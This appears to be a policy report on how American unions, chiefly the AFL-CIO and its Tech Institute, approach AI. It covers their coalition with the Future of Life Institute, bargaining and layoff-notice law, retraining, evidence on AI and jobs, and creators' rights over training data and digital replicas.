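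Labor organizations had already had a chance to call for a prohibition on superintelligence. On 22 October 2025, one week after the AFL-CIO released its priorities, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) launched its *Statement on Superintelligence*, which makes only that demand and sets almost the same conditions for lifting the prohibition as the declaration does. Its introduction lists "human economic obsolescence and disempowerment" first among the concerns that superintelligence raises, so unions had reason to be interested.

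There is no sign that the AFL-CIO or any of its unions signed the statement. *Prince Harry, Meghan Markle join with Steve Bannon and Steve Wozniak* (O'Brien, 2025) described the signers as computer scientists, economists, artists, evangelical leaders and conservative commentators. FLI's own announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), now dated March 2026, names a retired admiral, an adviser to the pope and several Nobel laureates, but no union or union leader. The statement has more than 71,000 signatures, so some union members have very probably signed as individuals. But FLI would have had every reason to mention a national union's signature.

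Labor organizations may have joined the declaration because it covers more than the October statement, whose signers endorsed only a prohibition on superintelligence. The declaration has 32 other principles, so a union could sign it to support child safety or company liability and leave advocacy on superintelligence to its partners.

### Why the Tech Institute signed

In its statement, the Tech Institute explains that it signed because it agreed with the declaration's general direction and wanted work at the center of the debate. Attaching a supplement served that purpose immediately, because visitors to the declaration's page can now read the federation's eight priorities below principles that omit most of them. Signing also required little of the Tech Institute, since the signature created no legal duty and the supplement committed it only to positions the federation had already adopted.

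Weingarten gave the other documented reason for signing: lawmakers find a broad coalition harder to ignore than a single union. She called the group a "key demanding coalition", which Nguyen explained as a strategic alliance of political opponents. This was the AFT's reasoning, and the Tech Institute has not claimed it. But the AFT belongs to the AFL-CIO, so the federation's leaders probably knew the argument.

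Opposition to federal deregulation was probably also a motive, though the evidence is indirect. Anthony Aguirre of FLI told Nguyen that the US government was the one institution that would have put meaningful control on AI companies, but was now "backing them". The AFL-CIO had made a similar complaint in October, accusing the White House and some members of Congress of trying to shield the industry from liability and oversight. It had also endorsed the bipartisan effort in 2025 that removed a moratorium on state AI laws from Trump's budget bill.

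The two organizations kept working on federal law after March. The Tech Institute helped lead a letter urging Congress to center workers in AI legislation. FLI added its name after the letter went to Congress and by 7 May, about two months after labor organizations had supported FLI's own declaration, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026). In AFT's *Union Leaders Urge Congress to Reject the Great American AI Act*, Weingarten and Sara Nelson, the president of a flight attendants' union, gave a "hard no" to a bill that would override state AI laws and echoed the AFL-CIO's position. These later events fit a shared interest in stopping deregulation, but they cannot prove why the Tech Institute signed.

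The Tech Institute may also have wanted conservative allies. Wytkind told The Verge that AI regulation unites the two parties as almost no other issue does. According to the National Press Club's *AFL-CIO's Shuler says AI will be labor's next big battleground*, Shuler later promised to press lawmakers of both parties and complained that there was plenty of potential for legislation but "no one has the will". Republican legislators who would ignore a request from the AFL-CIO might listen to Steve Bannon or an evangelical leader. The declaration linked labor to such allies without requiring it to negotiate with them over labor law.

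The federation has not embraced every AI proposal with some support on both the left and the right. In June 2026 Shuler told Semafor that she was skeptical of one that would have leading AI companies give the government equity so that Americans could share the returns. She called the AFL-CIO's own plan "a more responsible way to use technology to benefit the people".

### The case against the alliance

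Some of labor's partners oppose unions on other matters. Glenn Beck, who signed the declaration, has harshly criticized teachers' unions for years. The Heritage Foundation, which did not sign but had two staff members at the New Orleans meeting, supports right-to-work laws, under which employees covered by a union contract need not pay the union anything. A union member might reasonably ask what labor gets from these partners. The unions' names help the coalition look broad, but none of the declaration's principles requires conservatives who sign it and speak up for the American worker to accept that workers should be able to organize.

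Coalition members usually reply that AI is too urgent for old disagreements. Emilia Javorsky of FLI told Nguyen that she kept hearing in New Orleans that "We will not have the luxury of debating all of those other issues" if this one goes wrong. Joe Allen, the former *War Room* correspondent, compared AI to poison in the water supply, which most people would oppose regardless of party. Alan Minsky, who heads the Progressive Democrats of America, could not foresee political opposition to the declaration from either side.

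This reply is persuasive about dangers that would affect everyone, since disputes about union dues would hardly matter if people lost control of AI systems. It is less persuasive about AI at work, where the right to bargain is labor's main means of controlling the technology rather than one of "those other issues". A union that sets aside the argument about bargaining for the sake of unity also sets aside most of what it wanted from AI policy. The Tech Institute avoided this by putting bargaining first on its attached list, but its partners did not have to agree to the list.

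There is also some evidence that the alliance is fragile. In March 2026 Humans First, a campaign group that signed the declaration and employs Allen, held a meeting in a New York church hall, where he represented Trump's supporters. One of the organizers, Jeremy Ornstein, had become known through the anti-Trump Sunrise Movement. Exactly a month later the group said it would become an organization of "grassroots conservatives" under Amy Kremer, a Tea Party veteran, according to the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA*.

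A partisan group can still be a useful ally on particular bills. Spitfire News reported that Kremer led Humans First members to the office of Florida's Republican House speaker, Daniel Perez, to demand that he pass an AI bill backed by Governor Ron DeSantis. They were confronting a leader of their own party over AI regulation, which is the kind of pressure Weingarten hoped for. But the bill would have required a parent's permission before a child could open an account with a companion chatbot, and it did not address employment. The defeat of the state-law moratorium in 2025 is a better precedent for labor, since it preserved the states' power to regulate AI at work. Even so, conservatives could support that result without supporting unions, whereas voting for a stronger right to bargain would mean supporting them.

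## Protecting jobs: bargaining, notice and retraining

Five of the AFL-CIO's demands concern jobs: bargaining before employers introduce AI, notice of job cuts, income support, retraining, and a role for workers in publicly funded AI research. The federation describes each demand in a few sentences and gives no figures, so the best way to see what the demands would change is to compare them with existing layoff laws.

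### Bargaining over new technology

A union has more influence over new technology before the employer has chosen a system. At that stage, it can ask for a slower rollout, a promise of no layoffs or a share of the savings. Once the employer has signed with a supplier and promised the savings to shareholders, the union can do little more than negotiate the terms on which workers leave.

Some unions have already written such terms into contracts. The Culinary Union in Las Vegas negotiated extra severance pay and benefits for members who lose their jobs to technology, and employers there must bargain with it over any decision to introduce AI. The International Longshoremen's Association won a contract that prohibits fully automated technology. If an employer breaks these terms, the dispute usually goes to an arbitrator, whose ruling binds both sides.

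Without such a clause, a union has to rely on the National Labor Relations Act (NLRA), the 1935 law that gives most private-sector employees the right to bargain collectively. An employer must bargain with its workers' union over "wages, hours, and other terms and conditions of employment". That means meeting the union, giving it the information it needs and considering its proposals in good faith. An employer that refuses commits an unfair labor practice, and the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) can order it to bargain and to pay workers for lost wages.

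The duty to bargain gives workers information, time and some leverage, but the employer never has to agree. If good-faith talks end in deadlock, the employer can generally go ahead with its plan, and the union must then decide whether to strike.

### Decisions and their effects

It is also uncertain whether the duty covers the decision to replace people with AI or only what happens to them afterward. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *First National Maintenance Corp. v. NLRB* (1981). The company was losing money on a contract to supply about 35 cleaning and maintenance workers to a nursing home in Brooklyn. The workers voted for a union in March 1977. In July the company gave them three days' notice of dismissal and refused the union's request for a delay to bargain.

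The Court held, seven to two, that the company had no duty to bargain over its decision to end the contract but did have to bargain over the effects. The union eventually secured severance pay. The AFL-CIO had filed a brief on the losing side. Effects bargaining can also cover transfers, but a union that can discuss only effects has little leverage because the employer has already made the main decision.

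The Court reached this result by weighing how much bargaining would benefit labor relations against the burden it would place on the business. It contrasted the nursing home case with *Fibreboard* (1964), in which a manufacturer had to bargain over replacing its own maintenance workers with a contractor's. The manufacturer had to bargain because the same work continued in the same plant, the company invested no new capital, and it wanted to reduce labor costs, which a union can help do by offering concessions.

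In a footnote, the U.S. Supreme Court expressly declined to decide how its ruling applied to automation. An AI layoff can resemble either *Fibreboard* or *First National Maintenance*. It is close to *Fibreboard* if a company cuts its wage bill by replacing support agents with software that answers the same calls, especially if the company rents the software and invests little capital. It is closer to *First National Maintenance* if the company drops a whole line of business and uses AI to build a different one. Many employers will want both to cut wages and to change their business, and the union will usually know less about these motives than management does.

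The facts of a case occasionally reveal the employer's motive. In one case, an employer laid off cinema projectionists years after introducing the technology that supposedly made them unnecessary. A federal appeals court concluded from the delay that the employer was simply cutting labor costs.

A union contract can also remove the employer's duty to bargain over automation. Many contracts contain a management-rights clause, in which the union gives up its right to bargain over certain decisions. The NLRB has changed its standard for how specific such a clause must be more than once, so a general clause written before the AI boom may or may not let an employer automate without bargaining.

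### The proposed changes to bargaining law

The Tech Institute and three partner organizations are publishing a series of policy briefs on AI and work. The second, the Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI*, came out on 30 November 2026. It argues that workers know best how AI affects their jobs and what protection they need, but that they need unions to win it because employers already have more power in the labor market. The brief cites union contracts that limit surveillance and protect workers against displacement, and it recommends strengthening bargaining through bills such as the Protecting the Right to Organize (PRO) Act.

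Labor's main response to AI is the PRO Act, a bill that unions wanted long before chatbots. It would increase the penalties for union busting and give more protection to workers who try to organize their colleagues, according to the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank. A companion bill, the Public Service Freedom to Negotiate Act, would strengthen organizing rights for public employees, whom the NLRA does not cover. The PRO Act also came first in an earlier agenda, the Economic Policy Institute's *A worker-centered approach to policy in the era of AI*.

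Penalties and organizing rights could affect the outcome even though they would not settle whether an employer has to bargain over the decision to adopt AI. More workplaces would have a union, and an employer that only has to listen to its union will listen more carefully if the union can call an effective strike.

### Notice of job cuts

The AFL-CIO asks for "proper advanced notice of a reduction in jobs or job functions", but doesn't say how many days. The main U.S. federal law on such notice is the 1988 *Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification Act* (WARN Act). It generally requires private employers with at least 100 full-time employees to give 60 days' written notice before a plant closing or mass layoff. The notice goes to the workers' union, or to each affected worker if there is no union, and to state and local officials.

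A plant closing is the shutdown of a site, or of a facility or "operating unit" within it, in which at least 50 full-time employees lose their jobs within 30 days. A mass layoff is any other job cut at a single site that affects at least 500 full-time employees, or at least 50 if they make up at least 33% of the full-time staff there. An employer can give less notice if it could not reasonably have foreseen the circumstances, but it would struggle to argue this about a software project it had planned for months.

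An employer that ignores the law owes each worker back pay and benefits for the days of notice it failed to give, up to 60 days. It may also owe a civil penalty of up to $500 a day for failing to notify the local government. A federal court cannot stop the layoff. An employer that wants people gone immediately can therefore lay them off without notice and pay roughly what it would have paid to keep them on the payroll for the notice period.

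Enforcement depends entirely on lawsuits because the Department of Labor has no power to investigate, according to the Congressional Research Service's 2013 primer, *Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act*. In 2003, government auditors found matching notices on file for 717 closings and layoffs that appeared to require them, but none for another 1,257. Those figures are old, but the federal rules have hardly changed since. The House voted in 2007 to extend the notice period to 90 days, but the Senate took no action. Some states have stricter laws, with longer notice or lower thresholds.

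The AFL-CIO's reference to "job functions" would go well beyond the WARN Act. If an insurer gives half of its claims adjusters' tasks to software but keeps all the adjusters, federal law does not require notice. Under the AFL-CIO's wording, the insurer should tell the adjusters early enough for them to learn other skills. Employers would reasonably ask how large a change must be to require notice, since office software alters people's tasks all the time.

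### Income support and retraining

Notice gives people time to look for work but doesn't replace their income once the job has ended. *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* (Beech, 2026), the first brief in the same series, proposes to meet the AFL-CIO's demand for income support through unemployment insurance, the state benefits that employers fund through payroll taxes. States would pay larger benefits for longer and adopt broader, more consistent eligibility rules. At present, an employer's tax rate usually rises when its former workers claim benefits, which gives it a reason to contest their claims. Beech also wants to align employers' incentives with workers' access to benefits.

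Beech is wary of a separate program for people who lose their jobs to AI, because someone would have to decide which job losses AI had caused, and Congress would have to keep renewing the program. Trade Adjustment Assistance, which offered help to workers who lost their jobs to foreign competition, is a precedent. Proving the cause would be even harder with AI. An employer might buy an AI system, lose a customer and reorganize a department in the same quarter, and the workers it dismissed would have no way of knowing which of these was the reason. A better general system would help them without requiring them to prove the cause.

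The AFL-CIO criticizes "low-quality Band-aid training programs" and prefers joint programs, particularly registered apprenticeships, in which people earn a wage while they learn and finish with a recognized credential. It describes the unions' own training centers as the country's largest training institution after the Department of Defense. The AFL-CIO does not say what should happen to an employer that declines to take part, but governments could encourage participation by reserving training funds for joint programs.

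Some evidence supports the emphasis on credentials. *Workforce in motion* (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026), a study for the consulting firm McKinsey, estimates that about 11 million American workers in declining occupations may have to change jobs over the next decade. The estimate ranges from 6 million to 16 million, depending on how quickly employers automate. Only about one in seven of these workers could move into a growing job with little or no retraining, and about 85% of growing jobs require a credential or certification. These are projections, but they suggest that a short course in using chatbots would not be enough to move most displaced workers into growing jobs.

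Unions have competition in worker training. Former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo and former Indiana governor Eric Holcomb founded the nonprofit RAISE US in 2026, with more than $500 million for new forms of education and training. Its anchor partners include Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation, and its first programs are in Arkansas, Connecticut, Maryland and Utah, according to Boak (2026), in *AI is plowing through the workplace*. RAISE US plans to connect schools more closely with employers and is exploring corporate tax changes that would encourage companies to keep people working.

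Control of a retraining program matters because the people who run it decide which skills to teach and what counts as success, though a worker may not care who runs a course if it leads to a good job. An employer may be satisfied when its staff can use a new system, while a union is more likely to ask whether the skill would help them get a job elsewhere. Apprenticeships also have an advantage over most retraining because apprentices start with a job, whereas even an excellent course helps very little if employers are not hiring when it ends.

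### Workers in publicly funded research

The last demand concerns technology that does not exist yet. When governments fund AI research, the AFL-CIO wants them to require that workers and unions be included from the beginning. It argues that workers often end up using the systems and know the daily work better than a distant engineer. A nurse might point out in the first month of a project that an alarm will go off too often, which is much cheaper than finding out after hospitals have bought the system.

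In this case the government would have to act, by making worker participation a condition of its grants. The federation does not say whether a research team that refused would lose its funding, though it presumably would, or whether workers could block a project or only advise on it. More importantly, private companies pay for most of the AI systems that now worry unions. A condition on public grants would not apply to a company that uses its own money to develop a replacement for call center staff.

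### An employer that replaces 300 people

Suppose a company has 1,000 full-time employees at one site and dismisses 300 of them on the same day because an AI system can do their work. Under the WARN Act, a mass layoff must affect either at least 500 employees or at least 50 who make up at least 33% of the site's workforce. The 300 are only 30% of the workforce, so the cut is not a mass layoff, and federal law would let the company dismiss them without advance notice.

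The result is different if the 300 make up an entire customer service department. Federal regulations define an operating unit as a distinct product, operation or work function, so closing the department counts as a plant closing and requires 60 days' notice. The company could not avoid the requirement by keeping a few agents for difficult calls, because a unit has shut down once its work has effectively ceased, even if some employees remain. But because software still answers the calls, the company could argue that the work never ceased. It would be strange if workers had fewer rights when software replaced their whole department than when the company closed it, but the law was written before this problem arose.

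The 33% test excludes part-time employees, and it counts anyone who has worked at the company for less than six of the past 12 months as part-time. If 100 of the 1,000 employees were part-time and the company dismissed none of them, it would have cut 300 of 900 full-time jobs, or 33.3%, and would owe notice. In the original case, another 40 dismissals within 90 days would also trigger the notice requirement, unless the company could show that they had a separate cause.

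The company could also cut the same 300 jobs without dismissing anyone. If about 150 people leave voluntarily each year and it replaces none of them, the jobs will be gone in two years. The WARN Act does not apply to voluntary departures, however many there are.

The table compares what the 300 could expect if the company dismissed them.

| Protection | Notice | Say over the decision | Money and training | If the employer refuses |
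|---|---|---|---|---|
| The declaration alone | None | None that workers could enforce | A general call to share prosperity | No penalty |
| Current law, no union | None at 30%; 60 days if a whole unit closes | None | Unemployment insurance for those who qualify | Back pay and benefits for up to 60 days, if it owed notice |
| Current law, with a union but no AI clause | As above, plus time to bargain over effects | Possibly, if the facts resemble *Fibreboard* | Whatever the union can negotiate | NLRB order to bargain, sometimes with back pay |
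| Union contract with terms like those in Las Vegas | Whatever the contract sets | Bargaining before AI arrives | Extra severance pay and benefits | Usually arbitration |
| The AFL-CIO's priorities as law | Required, but length not stated | Bargaining before AI arrives | Income support and retraining | Not stated for these demands |

The declaration would give the 300 workers an argument to use in public, but not before a court or an arbitrator. A good contract would give them the strongest protection they could enforce today, but only if the union negotiated it before the company made its plans. The AFL-CIO's priorities would extend similar protection to many more people, but Congress would first have to set the number of days' notice, the level of benefits and the penalties.

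### Evidence on AI and employment

The example assumes dismissals, but most of the evidence so far points to slower hiring. The best-known recent figure comes from a November 2026 study by the Burning Glass Institute, a labor market research organization, and RAISE US. They projected white-collar employment to the present from its 2005 to 2019 growth and found that the United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than the projected 33.4 million. Irwin and Brown (2026) report in *1m+ missing jobs* that white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs.

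The researchers concluded that employers had never hired the missing workers, rather than laying them off. In the year to June 2026, the entry-level share of job postings was 3% to 8% below its recent average in industries that use AI widely, but it barely changed in the wider economy. This doesn't prove that AI was the cause, and the researchers mention higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as other possible causes. A trend line is also a weak guide to what would have happened otherwise, and a different starting year would give a different shortfall. RAISE US has an interest in the subject because job losses strengthen the case for its retraining programs.

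*Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, a Stanford study by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), used payroll records covering millions of workers up to June 2026. It found no widespread job loss across the economy. But among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations with high exposure to AI, employment was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of their less exposed peers. Experienced workers showed no such gap. The gap came mostly from reduced hiring and was concentrated in occupations where people mainly use AI to do tasks in place of a person.

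The gap remained when Brynjolfsson and colleagues excluded technology firms and when they accounted for interest rates and remote work. It shrank when they controlled for education, and it was larger in their payroll sample than in national surveys. Some of the trends had started before generative AI. They call their results descriptive rather than causal, which seems right.

National survey data on recent graduates look much less alarming. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, examined unemployment among recent graduates from June to August 2026, when many look for their first job. They compared it with the four previous summers and with unemployment among older graduates and young people without a degree. Unemployment among recent graduates did not rise significantly in any of these comparisons. This was also true when they included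 people who wanted a job but had stopped looking or not yet started.

The two studies can both be correct. A graduate who can't find work as a programmer and takes a store job instead lowers employment in an exposed occupation without adding to unemployment. Surveys also include relatively few recent graduates, so they can miss a moderate change. The Yale Budget Lab reached a similar result to Fairlie and Wu's in October, finding no clear link between AI use and employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

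Pay may be changing instead of employment, though the studies conflict. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), written for the investment firm Apollo, compared 321 occupations between 2015 and 2025, using records of how people used the chatbot Claude. It found no effect on employment, but a 6.7% decline in real wage growth after 2023 in the occupations that used AI most. The decline was 10.7% for the lowest-paid quarter of workers, while top earners saw no significant change. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found changes in employment but not in base pay. The two studies use different data and measures of exposure, and neither settles the question.

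If AI affects jobs mainly by reducing hiring, labor's demands fit the problem poorly. Notice and severance pay help people who already have a job, unemployment insurance generally requires a work history, and unions do not usually bargain for applicants. Apprenticeships are the exception, because they bring new workers into jobs. Irwin and Brown describe an essay by Gene Sperling, an economic adviser to three Democratic presidents, that proposes using revenue from AI's productivity gains to create jobs in fields such as caregiving and education. Sperling argues that workers can demand better pay when jobs are plentiful. None of the AFL-CIO's five demands would create jobs directly.

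Uncertainty about the pace of job loss is a reason to treat the demands differently from one another. Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation*, a think tank paper from November 2026, argues that this uncertainty is no excuse for failing to help workers now. The argument is convincing for unemployment insurance, since the government spends little on extra benefits if few people lose their jobs. It is less convincing for rules that delay useful technology, because the delay holds back the technology's benefits even if the feared layoffs never come.

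### Workers without a union

Only about one American employee in ten belongs to a union, and the share in private companies is lower. A right to bargain over AI is of little practical use to everyone else. The white-collar workers in the Burning Glass study are particularly hard for unions to represent, because many of them work in offices that have never had a union. The NLRA also excludes supervisors and managers, although the WARN Act covers them.

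One reply is to organize these workers. The Roosevelt Institute's *A Call for Proactive, Worker-Powered AI Governance* urges unions to do so in the sectors most exposed to AI and least unionized. This is sensible but slow, since workers must usually win an election and then negotiate a first contract at each workplace, while a company can buy an AI system in an afternoon. The PRO Act's penalties might speed up organizing by making illegal resistance more expensive for employers.

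Other supporters of labor want sectoral bargaining, in which one negotiation sets terms for a whole industry, including companies whose workers have no union. An industry standards board does something similar through government, with worker and employer representatives helping to set minimum conditions. The Roosevelt Institute's *Building Worker Power in an AI Economy* (November 2026) proposes both as ways to give workers more power over AI. The Center for American Progress's *Sectoral Bargaining Is Key to Protecting Workers During AI Transition* (October 2026) concludes that high union membership is sometimes not enough by itself.

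Industry-wide terms would also weaken employers' usual objection that they cannot afford protections their competitors do not provide. But a national system would require major changes to American labor law, and Congress has not passed even the more modest PRO Act. Until Congress acts, workers without a union would gain more from better notice rules and unemployment benefits, which apply without union representation.

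### The cost of slower adoption

Employers can object that bargaining delays technology that would make everyone richer. Over the long run, wages rise because workers produce more, and a company that adopts AI late may lose customers to earlier adopters. Its workers could then lose their jobs anyway. The U.S. Supreme Court similarly warned in 1981 that a duty to bargain over closures could give unions "a powerful tool for achieving delay". The objection is strongest against outright bans, such as the one in the longshoremen's contract, because they apply however much the technology improves.

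The objection that these protections slow AI adoption is weaker against a duty to bargain, because that duty ends at deadlock and the employer can then proceed. Labor's supporters also dispute the assumption that faster adoption is better. Liz Shuler has argued that contract protections help companies too, because AI that makes people's jobs easier raises productivity, according to People's World's *AFL-CIO’s Shuler*. Equitable Growth's *Boosting U.S. worker power and voice in the AI-enabled workplace* argues more fully that employers have more reason to invest in skills and compete on quality if minimum standards and bargaining make it harder for them to compete by cutting labor costs.

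The paper's case study of Deutsche Telekom, the German telecommunications company, is a useful example of how a large employer can involve workers in decisions about AI. But German law gives employees much stronger rights to take part in such decisions than American law does, and one company's experience cannot show how bargaining would affect productivity across an economy.

Workers cannot assume that higher productivity will raise their pay. Edlich and Slok interpret their results as a sign that companies are keeping the gains from AI while wages in exposed occupations grow more slowly. If they are right, faster adoption without bargaining could raise output and still leave many workers who use AI worse off. Bargaining can win workers a share of the gains only if the company makes them, so a union has its own reason to accept useful technology, provided that it can negotiate how the gains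 are divided.

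## Protecting creative work: consent, payment and likeness

The declaration's preamble lists creators first among the people AI might replace, but none of the 33 principles mentions copyright, a person's likeness or payment for training data. The AFL-CIO made labor's demand for "explicit consent and compensation" before AI trains on creative works in the third of its October 2025 priorities. It also warned there that athletes, like workers in the creative industries, could have their voices and likenesses stolen.

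These harms have different remedies. If a company copies a novel to train a model, the novelist can turn to copyright law. An actor whose voice a company clones needs a right over digital replicas, which are computer-made copies of a real person's voice or likeness. If a studio generates a character that resembles nobody in particular, actors have to rely mainly on their union contract.

SAG-AFTRA has dealt with all of these problems, but it signed the declaration without attaching a note and does not appear to have publicly explained why it signed. Its 2025 response to Tilly Norwood, an AI-generated "actress", suggests a motive. The union said it opposed "the replacement of human performers by synthetics", according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Refutes the Idea of ‘AI Actors’ Like Tilly Norwood*. This position is close to the declaration's rejection of a race to replace. The Future of Life Institute's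 list of individual signers also includes Ed Newton-Rex, whose organization Fairly Trained certifies AI companies that get permission for their training data.

### Training on works without permission

Training a model usually involves copying works into a dataset, and copying requires the copyright owner's permission unless an exception applies. AI companies rely on the fair use exception, which American courts apply by weighing four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount taken, and the effect on the work's market. If training is fair use, the company doesn't need consent or a license.

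The first American appeals court to rule on AI training and fair use decided against the AI company, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*. ROSS Intelligence, a start-up, built a legal search engine to compete with Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' research service. Its contractors wrote about 25,000 training memos, each pairing a legal question with passages from judicial opinions. They based many of the questions on Westlaw's headnotes, its editors' short statements of legal points. A trial judge found that ROSS had infringed the copyright in 2,243 headnotes.

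The Third Circuit upheld that decision on 29 September 2026. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) called the dispute "an ordinary copyright case". The headnotes were original enough for copyright, and ROSS had used them for a very similar purpose, hoping to compete directly with Westlaw.

The ruling may not help a novelist much. ROSS's system only returned passages from existing opinions and did not generate text. A novelist suing a chatbot company would have to persuade a court to extend the reasoning to a system that writes new text, and the company would answer that a general-purpose chatbot has a very different purpose from a novel. The decision binds only the federal trial courts in Pennsylvania, New Jersey, Delaware and the Virgin Islands. Not all writers' groups welcomed it. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in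 Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court misapplied merger, the doctrine that denies copyright to wording when there are very few ways to express an idea.

Two federal trial judges in California ruled for AI companies in June 2025. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup found that training on books was fair use and compared it to people learning to write by reading. Two days later, in *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta, but mainly because the 13 authors who sued had offered too little evidence of harm to the market for their books. Chhabria thought that training without permission would often be illegal.

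The judges disagreed about whether it counts as harm when AI-written books take sales from human authors without copying anyone's sentences. Alsup thought it did not, because copyright does not protect authors from new competitors. Chhabria thought it could, because the company created the competitor by copying the authors' books. Chhabria's view is much closer to labor's, and the AFL-CIO's demand will depend heavily on which view the appeals courts adopt.

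In March 2026, SAG-AFTRA agreed with the Trump administration that courts should settle disputes over AI training "without the need for new legislation", according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA ‘Strongly Supports’ Trump’s AI Policy Framework, Says Members ‘Deserve Protection’*. This is a gamble, because if the appeals courts follow Alsup, creators will have no general right to refuse training unless Congress gives them one. The AFL-CIO wants public agencies to require that the AI systems they use respect intellectual property rights. That would help even if creators lost in court, because an agency could set its own terms of purchase without waiting for a ruling on fair use.

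### Who gives consent in film and television

Even a clear victory for copyright owners would not let most writers and actors refuse the use of their work in AI training. A studio normally owns the copyright in a screenplay it commissions, and an actor generally owns no copyright in a filmed performance. The studio would therefore decide whether to license the film, and it would collect the fee.

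The Writers Guild of America (WGA) and SAG-AFTRA addressed this in their 2026 contracts with the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers, which bargains for the studios. According to the WGA's summary of its contract, a company must notify the guild in writing if it licenses writers' work to train a commercial generative system. The guild can then ask to discuss the license, including any payment for writers. WGA members ratified the contract in April by 4,282 votes to 456.

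SAG-AFTRA won a similar clause, which the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) describes in more detail. A producer must give notice and hold a meeting if an unaffiliated company pays it for the right to train a publicly available commercial system on members' performances. A studio would apparently not have to do either if it trained a model for its own use or licensed its films to a sister company.

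Neither clause lets the union block a license or requires the studio to share the money. The AFL-CIO asks for consent and compensation, but Hollywood's unions have so far won the right to know about certain licenses and discuss them. Even so, a union that knows what studios charge can ask for a specific share in the next negotiation. Both contracts run until 2030.

### Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement

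In *Bartz*, Alsup ruled that Anthropic's training of its models was fair use, and so was scanning printed books that the company had bought. But Anthropic had also downloaded more than seven million files from pirate libraries to build a permanent collection, which he held was not fair use. Authors brought a class action over the pirated files, and Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion before trial. The court gave the settlement final approval in July 2026, according to The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (November 2026).

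The settlement covers about 482,000 books and pays roughly $3,100 for each before legal fees. For most trade books, the default is an even split between author and publisher, so the author gets at most $1,550. The payment per book is about four times the $750 minimum that a court could have awarded for each work infringed. The maximum was $30,000, or $150,000 if the infringement was willful. Anthropic therefore faced a possible award of between $360 million and $72 billion if it lost, which helps explain why it settled.

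This payment was not consent, because Anthropic had already copied the books. If it had asked first, authors could have refused, set conditions or held out for more money. Instead, an author who would have rejected any offer received the same amount per book as one who would gladly have sold a license for $500. Authors could leave the class and sue separately, but they could no longer prevent the copying. Anthropic agreed to destroy the pirated files, but it did not have to destroy its models.

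The settlement makes piracy expensive, but it does not establish the rule that labor wants. It does not require Anthropic to ask authors for permission in the future, and it leaves in place Alsup's ruling that training itself was fair use. Under that reasoning, a company could buy a used copy of every book, scan it and train on it without paying the authors anything.

### Copying a voice or a face

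Copyright protects a recording, but not the voice or face of the person in it. Several states have passed laws to fill this gap, and SAG-AFTRA's timeline of its AI campaigns lists some of them. Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024 protects people's voices and likenesses against AI cloning. California now requires the estate's consent for many replicas of dead performers. For living performers, another California law stops courts from enforcing certain replica clauses if they are vague and the performer had neither a lawyer nor a union. Illinois has a similar law.

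The NO FAKES Act would create a national right to control the use of one's likeness. SAG-AFTRA drafted the original version in 2023 with the trade associations for record companies and film studios, and OpenAI supported the bill the following year. The Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved a new version on 18 June 2026 (McDermott, 2026, *Senate Judiciary Moves NO FAKES Act One Step Closer to Passage*). Both houses must still pass it before the new Congress begins in January 2027, or its supporters will have to start again with a new bill.

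Under the bill, a singer who finds a song posted in a cloned version of their voice could notify the platform, which would have to remove the song if the singer had not licensed it. A platform that failed to meet its obligations could owe up to $750,000 per work, according to Tech Times' *NO FAKES Act Heads to Senate Vote June 18* (2026), written shortly before the committee vote. A penalty that large gives platforms a reason to act quickly, but it may also encourage them to remove lawful parody when in doubt. SAG-AFTRA acknowledges this danger and wants strong First Amendment safeguards, since its members also work in satire and films about real people.

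A replica law mainly helps against people who never asked for permission. It does less for an actor whose employer asks for permission on the first day of work, which SAG-AFTRA's contracts address.

SAG-AFTRA's 2023 film and television contract ended a strike in which AI was one of the main issues. It required consent and payment for digital replicas, whether a studio made them on set or from other material. Studios also needed consent to prompt an AI system with a performer's name and features to create a face with a recognizable feature, such as the performer's eyes or nose. But when members asked whether a producer could refuse to hire someone who withheld consent, the union answered, "The short answer is yes." A little-known actor who needs the work may not feel free to refuse, unlike a star who can do so and keep the part.

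The 2025 video game agreement, which also followed a strike, has more detailed rules on consent. A company must describe in writing how it will use the replica, and the performer must sign that description separately. The company must specify whether the replica will generate dialogue in real time, as a chatbot does, and whether it will say profanity or racial slurs. For most uses, the company cannot obtain consent for future games when it first hires the performer and must negotiate for it later, according to Technology Law's *Inside the New SAG-AFTRA Interactive Media Agreement*.

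A company that uses a replica of a performer's voice in a game pays the performer by the line, and a line is about ten words. If the replica speaks 6,000 words, the company owes payment for about 600 lines at no less than the contract's minimum rate. Within 90 days of the game's release, it must also report which characters used replicas and how it calculated the pay. The report lets performers check their pay without having to play the whole game.

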